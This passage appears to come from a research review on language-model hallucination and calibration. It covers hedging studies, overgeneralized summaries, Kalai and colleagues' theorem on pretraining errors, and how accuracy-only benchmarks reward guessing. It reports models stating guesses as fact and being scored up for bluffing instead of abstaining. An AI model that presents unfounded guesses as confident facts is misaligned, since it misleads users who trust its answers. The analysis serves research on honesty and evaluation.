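| probably | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| apparently | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

On PopQA, the average confidence of answers with "probably" and answers with "possibly" differed by only 16 percentage points, about as much as individual answers varied around each average. Confidence depended more on the dataset than on the word. Answers with "possibly" on science questions had higher confidence than answers with "probably" on obscure facts, so a reader can't interpret the hedge without knowing how hard the question was for the model.

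HaluEval is an exception, with a gap of 43 points between the same two hedges. Across all datasets and models, however, the values lay close together, with a standard deviation that averaged between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. Liu and Cohan argue that this is not because internal confidence varied too little, since it usually ranged from 0 to 1 within a dataset. But a wide range only partly rules out that explanation. If most answers on an easy test have confidence near 1, a few very uncertain ones can widen the range while the averages still have little room to differ.

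The internal confidence that a hedge reflected on one dataset was also a poor guide to what it reflected on another. For GPT-5, predicting internal confidence from a sentence's hedge gave an average error of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one. The error was also larger on a different dataset for every other model.

The order of the hedges looks more reliable, but for some models this depends heavily on including unhedged sentences. For most models, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68, where 1 means an identical order. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B kept their order.

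Even whether a sentence is hedged can be a poor guide to the model's internal confidence. On the science questions, GPT-5's unhedged sentences had an average internal confidence of 0.74, while its sentences with "most likely" averaged 0.81. In one answer, GPT-5 said it was "not completely sure" who wrote the first episode of the television series *Lost*, although its internal confidence in the names was 0.80.

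Larger models within a family generally used hedges more consistently, but they did not separate them better. Liu and Cohan also told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty, but the values of different hedges then moved closer together in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

These results come from short answers by models that were told to hedge and had little or no room to reason first. People also use "likely" differently in different settings, and the study had no human comparison group to show whether they hedge more consistently than the models when asked the same questions repeatedly.

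### Hesitant phrases that express no particular doubt

In its review of earlier work, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes models as favoring decisiveness and using few hedges. Bakhshi's *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found a different pattern in argumentative essays. It compared 75 texts by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 600,000 tokens in total. All the human texts date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it could not have helped write them.

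Bakhshi distinguishes genuine markers of certainty or doubt from performed hesitancy. A genuine marker, such as "judging by the biopsy results", shows how strong a claim is or what it rests on. Performed hesitancy sounds cautious without identifying any source of doubt. Examples are "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers" and "It depends on how one defines causation" when no definition follows.

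| Markers per sentence | Experts | Other human writers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |

The model texts contained about 12 instances of performed hesitancy per 105-sentence essay, twice the human rate. They also had more genuine markers than the texts by non-experts. Dividing the averages in the table gives about two genuine markers for each performed one in the model texts, three in the non-experts' texts and five in the experts'. Bakhshi's own ratio puts the models between the two human groups, but it adds 1 to the number of performed markers per sentence. That constant is much larger than the rates themselves, so it hides most of the difference.

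Bakhshi also found that 24% of the model texts ended by leaving the question open, compared with 8% of the non-expert texts and 3% of the expert texts. The model texts contained nearly twice as many groups of three parallel phrases as the expert texts. A passage can therefore sound polished and authoritative and still include many cautious phrases.

The instructions may account for part of this. Bakhshi asked the models, but not the human writers, to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi suspects that these instructions reduced performed hesitancy in the model texts, but they could just as well have prompted stock phrases about complexity. A language model labeled the texts, which were all English essays, without a formal check against human annotators. The study found no significant differences between the four models, but it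 had only 12 to 31 texts from each and could easily have missed some.

Bakhshi judged hesitancy from the text alone and did not measure internal confidence, so the study can't show that the models were certain when they used these phrases. Together with the results of Yona and colleagues and of Liu and Cohan, though, it shows that "models never hedge" is too simple. A model may state a date without hedging even though it gives different dates when asked again, and then hedge throughout an essay without indicating which claims are doubtful.

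### Findings that become broader in summaries

A claim can also become stronger without losing a hedge. Suppose a paper reports that a drug reduced pain in 40 adults over six weeks, and a summary states that the drug reduces pain. The summary turns a result about 40 people into a general rule by switching to the present tense and leaving out who was studied and for how long. A researcher counting hedges would score the two sentences the same, because neither contains a hedge.

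Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original research. Even when asked for accuracy, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of overgeneralization were 4.85 times as high in model summaries as in human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

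Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports this as models being "five times more likely" to oversimplify, but an odds ratio overstates the difference in frequency when the error is common. If people overgeneralized in 20% of summaries, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%, which is still a large difference but only 2.7 times as often.

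According to Live Science, asking chatbots for accuracy made them about twice as likely to overgeneralize as asking for a simple summary, and newer chatbots did worse than older ones. Gaskell (2025) adds in a blog summary that Claude was the most accurate and that the researchers suggest cautious, past-tense phrasing. The test included ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but developers have since released several generations of models, and it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

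In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on a summary's purpose. A short overview has to leave something out, and a reader who wants only the main idea may not need the sample size. The objection is weaker when the missing detail changes who the finding applies to. A doctor who reads that a drug works in general might give it to patients unlike any in the study.

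### Whether a calibrated model can still mislead

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that good calibration would not be enough to make a model communicate honestly. Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Calibration does not take wording into account, so the model is perfectly calibrated even if every reply reads "The answer is X." A user who trusts every reply will be wrong 30% of the time, with no warning about any particular answer.

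The argument depends on DeVilling's view that to assert something is to present oneself as being in a position to know it. On this view, an unqualified guess misleads even if nobody intended to deceive. Even a user who had learned from experience that 70% of a model's unqualified statements are right, and discounted them accordingly, would not know which ones to doubt. The confidence figures could help, but the user doesn't see them.

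A stronger reply is that hedging every sentence would tell readers nothing. This is true if every sentence is hedged equally, which some measures even reward. Yona and colleagues penalize needless hedges in individual answers, but their overall score gives every level of internal confidence equal weight. A model that worded every answer as a 50% chance would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than the 0.70 of the best model they tested, even though its wording would carry no information.

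DeVilling proposes that a model answer plainly when its confidence is above 90%, add a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and put its doubt first below 60%. Suppose it gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which three are wrong, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 16 are wrong. A reader who checks only the 40 hedged answers will find 16 of the 19 errors. If all 100 answers sounded the same, whether plain or hedged, a reader who checked 40 at random would find about eight.

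The reply therefore refutes the case for indiscriminate hedging, but not DeVilling's argument. Most of the benefit in this example comes from distinguishing hedged answers from unhedged ones, so his scheme doesn't need a fine scale of hedges. It does require models to reserve unhedged answers for high confidence. GPT-5's unhedged answers to the science questions had an average internal confidence of 0.74, well below his 90% threshold.

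## The mathematical case that prediction and accuracy scoring produce confident errors

Kalai and colleagues, three researchers then at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, offered an explanation for why a language model answers even when it has no basis for an answer. They released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The first part is a theorem about pretraining: a model that fits its training text well will generate some falsehoods, even if every sentence in that text is true. The second part is that most tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

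### Using a text predictor as a classifier

Every plausible text that a model might produce belongs either to the set *V* of valid texts, which includes "I don't know", or to the set *E* of texts with at least one error. The pretrained model gives each text *x* a probability *p̂*(*x*), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in *E*. The training text comes from another distribution, *p*, which the theorem assumes contains no errors.

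Now consider a different task, in which a program receives a text and has to decide whether it is valid. Half of the texts come from *p*, so they are valid. The other half are errors drawn at random from *E*, each with the same chance. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Pretraining never poses it, because nobody labels the training text as true or false, but anyone with access to the model's probabilities can use them to answer it. If *p̂*(*x*) is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid. Otherwise it counts as an error. The share of wrong decisions is the misclassification rate, err_iiv, and the theorem links it to the model's own error rate:

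$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$$

Here *T* is the set of texts above the threshold, which the classifier accepts. The term δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts from *T* and how often they occur in the training distribution. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong.

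An invented example shows the sizes of these terms. Every text has the form "Ana Ruiz was born on 3 May", and the training distribution mentions a large number of people equally often. The training sample happens to include the birthdays of 80% of them, which the model has memorized. The model has no information about the other 20% of birthdays, so it spreads their share of the probability evenly over 365 dates.

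As a classifier, this model accepts every birthday it has memorized and rejects every statement about anyone else, including the true ones. Those true statements make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The accepted statements make up 80% of both distributions, so δ is zero, and |*V*|/|*E*| is 1/364, or 0.3%. By the theorem, the error rate is therefore at least 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9% rather than 20% because a random date is right once in 365 attempts.

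### Why the bound holds

The proof deals separately with errors that the classifier accepts and valid texts that it rejects. Errors make up half of the test and are all equally likely, so each accepted error adds 1/(2|*E*|) to the misclassification rate. The classifier accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

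Rejected valid texts need another step, because a true statement that the model seldom generates is not itself an error. Let *B* be the set of texts at or below the threshold, and *p*(*B*) how often they occur in the training distribution. That distribution contains only valid texts, and valid texts are half of the test, so the rejected ones contribute *p*(*B*)/2 to the misclassification rate. The model also generates texts in *B*, at a rate that differs from *p*(*B*) by δ. Valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that rate, because *B* contains at most |*V*| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *p*(*B*) − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

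A program can avoid all errors by answering everything with "I don't know" or by repeating random sentences from error-free training text. The theorem holds for such programs too, but only because their δ is large. In the birthday example, a model that only repeated memorized birthdays would generate accepted statements 100% of the time instead of 80%. Its δ would be 20 percentage points, which cancels the 20% that comes from misclassification.

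Pretraining works against a large δ. Its standard objective is to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

The average covers the whole distribution, including text outside the training sample. A model that only repeats its sample gives a new true statement a probability of zero, so its loss on that statement, −log 0, is infinite. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that δ equals the slope of the loss when all probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero and the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, some rescaling would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

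A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it involves only one threshold. A model that knows nothing and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero. Real base models seem to be better calibrated than a small δ requires, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training (covered later).

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem yields a prediction only if there is an independent way to estimate how often a model will misclassify. Kalai and colleagues provide one for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from the rest of the text. They use an estimator that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she has not recorded is then about 20%.

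For a language model, the corresponding number is the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number *N* of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method satisfies

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta$$

where *E*_c is the set of wrong answers to question *c*. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. How close the bound comes to 20% depends on the amount of data. With a billion examples, the second and third terms take off about one percentage point. With a million, they take off 12.

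The predicted errors concern birthdays that never appear in the training text. A model can memorize the birthdays that appear once, and their number indicates how many never appear. The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not people. If Einstein's birthday appears 80 times and the birthdays of 20 other people appear once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people are singletons. The 20% error rate applies to a user who asks about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. A user who asks mostly about obscure people will get a higher share of wrong answers.

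Kalai and colleagues give the proof in the supplement to the *Nature* article. The answer to an unseen question is unrelated to anything in the training data, so the proof treats it as if it were drawn at random after training, which means no method can predict it.

The supplement also describes a learner that comes close to the bound. It memorizes every birthday in its training data. For any other person, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. This shows why adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model declines to give a particular birthday as often as writers do. Writers who give the date usually know it, but the model has to give a date just as often, even when it has not learned the birthday.

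### Tests of the link between rare facts and errors

The singleton bound extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). The earlier result tied the rate of false statements to facts that appear once in the training data, called monofacts, but it did not include prompts or the option to abstain. Miao and Kearns tested the earlier result experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025).

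Miao and Kearns's simplest models were bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records from IMDb, each with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records were repeated. As the rate rose, the share of generated records that were false increased in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

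The error rate's rise to only 50% is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration from its main term, the monofact rate, and both rose together. The monofact rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error rate. Miao and Kearns report that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, and they treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of change.

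They also fine-tuned modern language models on short biographies, deliberately repeating some training examples to make the models overconfident about the repeated facts. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples has this effect, and a smaller share of the model's output is then combinations it never saw. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight setups. There can therefore be a trade-off between better calibration and fewer falsehoods, as the theorem implies. The journal lists the study's reviewers by initials and employer, and these match Kalai and Vempala. The results still count, but a test without the theorists' involvement would be stronger evidence.

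The 2024 proof assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) question this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They point out that under this assumption, a model could make practically no discoveries, because a discovery is a true statement that nobody has written down yet. In science, known results make some untested claims much more plausible than others.

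Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws on the frontier makes on average one discovery for every falsehood. If the chance is 20%, it makes one for every four falsehoods. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the proposals against results newer than the models' knowledge. Training sets with more monofacts led to more correct proposals.

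This objection limits the theorem but doesn't refute it. The newer version makes a similar assumption explicit by defining arbitrary facts as ones whose answers are random and independent of each other. Birthdays fit that definition, but birthplaces often don't, because a person's name is a clue to the country. A model that uses such clues can make fewer errors than the singleton rate suggests.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

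Developers can still teach a model to decline to answer despite the pretraining bound, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

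"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including tests of graduate-level science and programming. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

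Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, as results from two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first comparison came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

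A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and this beats the zero points for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3, for example, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 40% sure can expect 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points from answering, so it should abstain. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

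| Penalty for an error | Answer only above | Expected score at 40% sure | Expected score at 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used penalties of this kind, and AA-Omniscience scores its overall index with a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the prompt states the penalty, as exam instructions do. They argue that no single penalty suits every question, since making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up how many people a lift can carry. They would add these stated penalties to the tests that already dominate leaderboards, because they think another specialized hallucination test would have little influence alongside all the tests that reward guessing.

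Such tests would also measure a kind of calibration without asking the model for percentages. If fewer than 75% of a model's answers are right when the stated threshold is 75%, it answers too readily.

### The experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects the score of a method that reduces hallucination, a simple consistency check. They ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the check, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if they don't, it abstains. Each cell in the next table shows the average score without the check, followed by the average score with it.

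| Model | No rule stated, penalty 0 | No rule stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

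When the prompt stated no rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, which is the score with a penalty of 0 for wrong answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. These scores imply that its wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see the seven-point drop and reject the method.

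With the rule in the prompt, the check helped all four models at every penalty. But at penalty 0, where the instructions said to guess, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and the gains were only one or two points.

Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, so the models had evidently been answering questions they could have recognized as doubtful. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models abstained more often but still scored below zero without the check, which is worse than declining every question. At a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

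The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but not that any developer has dropped one for this reason. In OpenAI's summary of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They describe an indirect influence, through developers who choose data, training methods and model versions by evaluation scores. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini suggests that this influence has limits, because the model was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. Later sections cover a more direct test, in which researchers reward abstention during training.

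Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state such a rule, and AA-Omniscience has the same limitation. For ordinary conversations, a developer would have to choose a default threshold, and the mathematics doesn't determine what it should be.

### Errors that rare facts do not explain

The singleton rate does not account well for invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as web pages, CVs, publication servers and the reference lists of other works, so few should be singletons. Yet models have often made up titles and authors. Kalai and colleagues raise this problem and reply that their result is a lower bound, so errors can exceed it. They add that the cause may be a poor model that stores publications less reliably than a database would.

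Letter counting is a clear example of the poor-model explanation. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters, so it miscounts even though the fact is neither rare nor arbitrary. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and gets the count right.

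No comparable demonstration exists for references, and the explanation risks fitting any result. The general theorem holds for every language model because it calculates the classification error rate, err_iiv, from the model's own probabilities. It links errors in generation to errors in classification, so it predicts errors only when something else, such as the randomness of birthdays, guarantees that classification will fail. When a model invents a paper, saying that it "misclassified an invalid reference" only restates that it invented the paper.

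Other causes of error fall outside the theorem or raise the error rate above its minimum. Real training text contains falsehoods, which models repeat. Questions can also differ greatly from anything in the training text, as with "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which looks like a more familiar riddle about feathers. A search tool can supply facts the model never learned, but guessing is still the best strategy on an accuracy test when the search finds nothing.

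### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues conclude in the preprint that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They disagree with news articles about the theorem's 2024 version and similar results, which have often concluded that hallucinations will never go away. They point out that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates by having it look up answers to a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, this system could not be calibrated in the sense of having a small δ. Chat models have gone through further training that may change δ, and the theorem sets no minimum for their errors.

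*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to reach the opposite conclusion. Its first proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines a "true" answer to each question that differs from what the model with the same number would answer. Every model is therefore wrong at least once.

They also claim that every model fails on infinitely many questions, but the proof as printed has a slip. It matches question *k* with model *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so each model is guaranteed only one failure. Matching questions to models in a sequence that returns to every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

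Another of their proofs uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every case. If a language model got only finitely many cases wrong, adding a list of corrections would produce a program that solves every case. Since that is impossible, the model must get infinitely many cases wrong.

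These proofs define a hallucination as any output other than the right answer. In the halting proof, the model can output only 0 or 1, so it can't decline to answer. Mohsin and colleagues do mention refusal, but they treat it as a different kind of failure, a sign that the model is incomplete. Kalai and colleagues respond to claims that hallucination is inevitable by pointing out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are compatible. No model can answer every question correctly, and Kalai and colleagues also expect accuracy to stay below 100%, but a model doesn't have to make up an answer to a question it can't solve. The first proof also defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, so it doesn't show how often models fail on questions that people actually ask.

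The practical dispute is over how many questions a model must leave unanswered. A lookup table is safe but not very useful, and the simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias showed how many correct answers a more useful model may have to withhold. Theoretical work reviewed in the preprint, by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), finds a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either generate some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

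Kalai and colleagues argue that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little ability has to estimate whether it is enough to answer.

### Guessing and tone

The argument explains why models give false answers better than it explains why the answers sound so sure. The learner that nearly meets the singleton bound gives each possible date for an unknown birthday a probability of about 1/365. This very low internal confidence fits the three different dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday, but the theorem does not explain why a model with so little confidence would state a date without a "perhaps".

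The scoring argument has a similar gap, because it compares answering with abstaining and leaves out hedged answers, which fall in between. If a grader checks only the date, "probably 3 July" earns the same mark as "3 July", so a model gains nothing by dropping the hedge. Some graders may treat a hedged answer as no answer, and accuracy scoring then favors a flat statement, but the proof doesn't show how common this is. Kalai and colleagues call their division into right, wrong and abstaining deliberately simple, and they would like future tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

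"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also notes that stating an exact level of confidence can sound strange, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". People who write down a birthday normally know it and have no reason to hedge. A model that learns from their sentences may learn to state a date without hedging, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen.

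## How models learn an authoritative tone from text

Encyclopaedias, textbooks and expert reports share an authoritative style that is impersonal, specific and unhedged. This style appears in millions of training documents, but a particular fact may appear in only one of them, or in none. When someone asks about an obscure subject, a model can therefore answer in the style of an expert without having learned the facts.

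### Form and fact in one entry

Suppose a user asks about Edith Marlowe, an invented botanist, and a model replies:

> Edith Marlowe (14 March 1871 – 2 November 1938) was an English botanist, best known for her work on mosses. Born in Shrewsbury, she became a Fellow of the Linnean Society in 1905.

| Part of the entry | Recurring form | One-off fact |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A name, then two dates in brackets | 14 March 1871, 2 November 1938 |
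| Description | "was an English botanist, best known for her work on" | Mosses |
| Birthplace | "Born in", then a town | Shrewsbury |
| Honor | "became a Fellow of", then a learned society and a year | The Linnean Society, 1905 |

A model can learn the middle column from any short biography, but the right-hand column only from text about Marlowe. It also learns patterns that limit what can plausibly go in the right-hand column: people die after they are born, botanists are more likely to join the Linnean Society than a society of engineers, and nobody becomes a fellow at 12. Its invented details therefore tend to fit together, and a reader who looks for contradictions may find none.

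If the model gives the bracket after Marlowe's name a probability of 0.9, the bracket adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, to the pretraining loss. If it has no information about her birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, the day and month add about 5.9. The model can learn to predict the bracket from any biography in the training text, but it can learn her birthday only from text about her.

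If one biography in 200 leaves out the date of birth, a model that matches this text gives a 99.5% probability to some date coming next, but only about 0.3% to each day of the year. It will write a date on almost every run, usually a different one each time, and it will do so without a "perhaps", as the writers it learned from did.

Models more reliably learn what recurs in their training text, and some facts recur as often as phrases do. Kalai and colleagues point out that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those facts appear repeatedly. Grammar, spelling and politeness also follow patterns a model can learn, unlike the one-off details behind the singleton rate.

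Even so, models don't copy human registers exactly. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that none of the models it tested produced a human-like distribution of linguistic features, even with up to three human examples in the prompt. An answer can therefore sound like an encyclopaedia to a reader and still differ from one in these measurements. The paper leaves open whether a model's style comes from its training data or from other choices, such as the post-training method.

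### How much doubt the text contains

Admissions of ignorance may be rare in the reference works that models train on, because people who don't know an answer seldom write a page about it. Doubt is common in some other kinds of training text. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted expressions of certainty and doubt on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, using a copy in the Pile, a popular collection of pretraining text. In answers, "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words, while "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 104 times. In questions, the figures were 222 and 280.

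People who answered questions therefore hedged more than people who asked them. These counts narrow the argument about missing admissions but don't refute it, because someone with no idea of the answer usually doesn't post one, and a hedge like "Maybe it's" still comes with a suggestion. A model has plenty of hedges to copy from online forums, but it may lack examples of writers admitting in a reference work that they have no information.

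People also use these phrases for purposes other than expressing confidence. In the samples that Zhou and colleagues read by hand, writers used "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or show that they belonged to a group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". They used "I think" 25 times to give polite instructions or corrections. Of 100 uses of "100%", 44 were negated, as in "not always 100% reliable", and only three expressed complete certainty. A model that learns from this usage will learn some hedges as ways to be polite. That may contribute to the performed hesitancy that Bakhshi found in model essays, although neither study tested this.

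### Phrases of certainty in a prompt

If models learn where phrases usually occur rather than how much confidence they express, adding such a phrase to a prompt could have odd effects. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 50 phrases. They asked a trivia question, started the answer with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and let the model complete it. They ran most of the analysis on an early GPT-3 model, with four sets of questions.

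GPT-3 averaged 47% accuracy after phrases that weakened a claim and 40% after phrases that strengthened it. On one set of questions, it answered 42% correctly after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Accuracy fell most after verbs that presuppose that what follows is true. With "We realize it's", GPT-3 named only 14% of capital cities correctly, although it named them all correctly with many other phrases.

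Zhou and colleagues suggest that the hedged prompts worked because the models were mimicking how people use these phrases, including the tendency to write "I'm sure" in questions rather than answers. Higher confidence does not explain the effect. On three of the four sets, among questions the model got right, the average probability of the correct answer was slightly lower after a hedge than after an expression of certainty. The rarity of a phrase does not explain it either, because the predictability of the phrases had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the answers.

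Percentages in the prompt were also poor guides to accuracy. When the prompt included "I'm 90% sure it's", 57% of answers on one set were right. In 21 of 28 comparisons across the four sets and seven phrasings, the correct answer was less probable with 100% in the prompt than with 90%.

The effect was smaller in a newer model. Hedges beat emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" by 7.6 percentage points for the main GPT-3 model, but by only 2.9 points for GPT-4 (82.2% versus 79.3%). The researchers supplied the phrases, so the experiment shows how wording affects the answer that follows, not whether a model's own "I'm certain" indicates that its answer is correct.

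### Misconceptions that people repeat

Marlowe's birthday is difficult for a model because it rarely appears in the training text, but some false statements appear there often. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the model's training text. The test has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, GPT-3 replied, "Coughing can help stop a heart attack."

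The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counts as truthful, so evasive answers raise these figures. The model gave answers that were both true and informative on 21% of the questions, and the person did so on 87%.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, larger models tended to be less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was "You smash a mirror," while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. In the related GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller.

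Part of this trend could come from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. The filtering could make that model look worse than smaller ones, but it can't fully explain the similar trend in GPT-Neo/J, which they did not use to filter the questions. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those questions.

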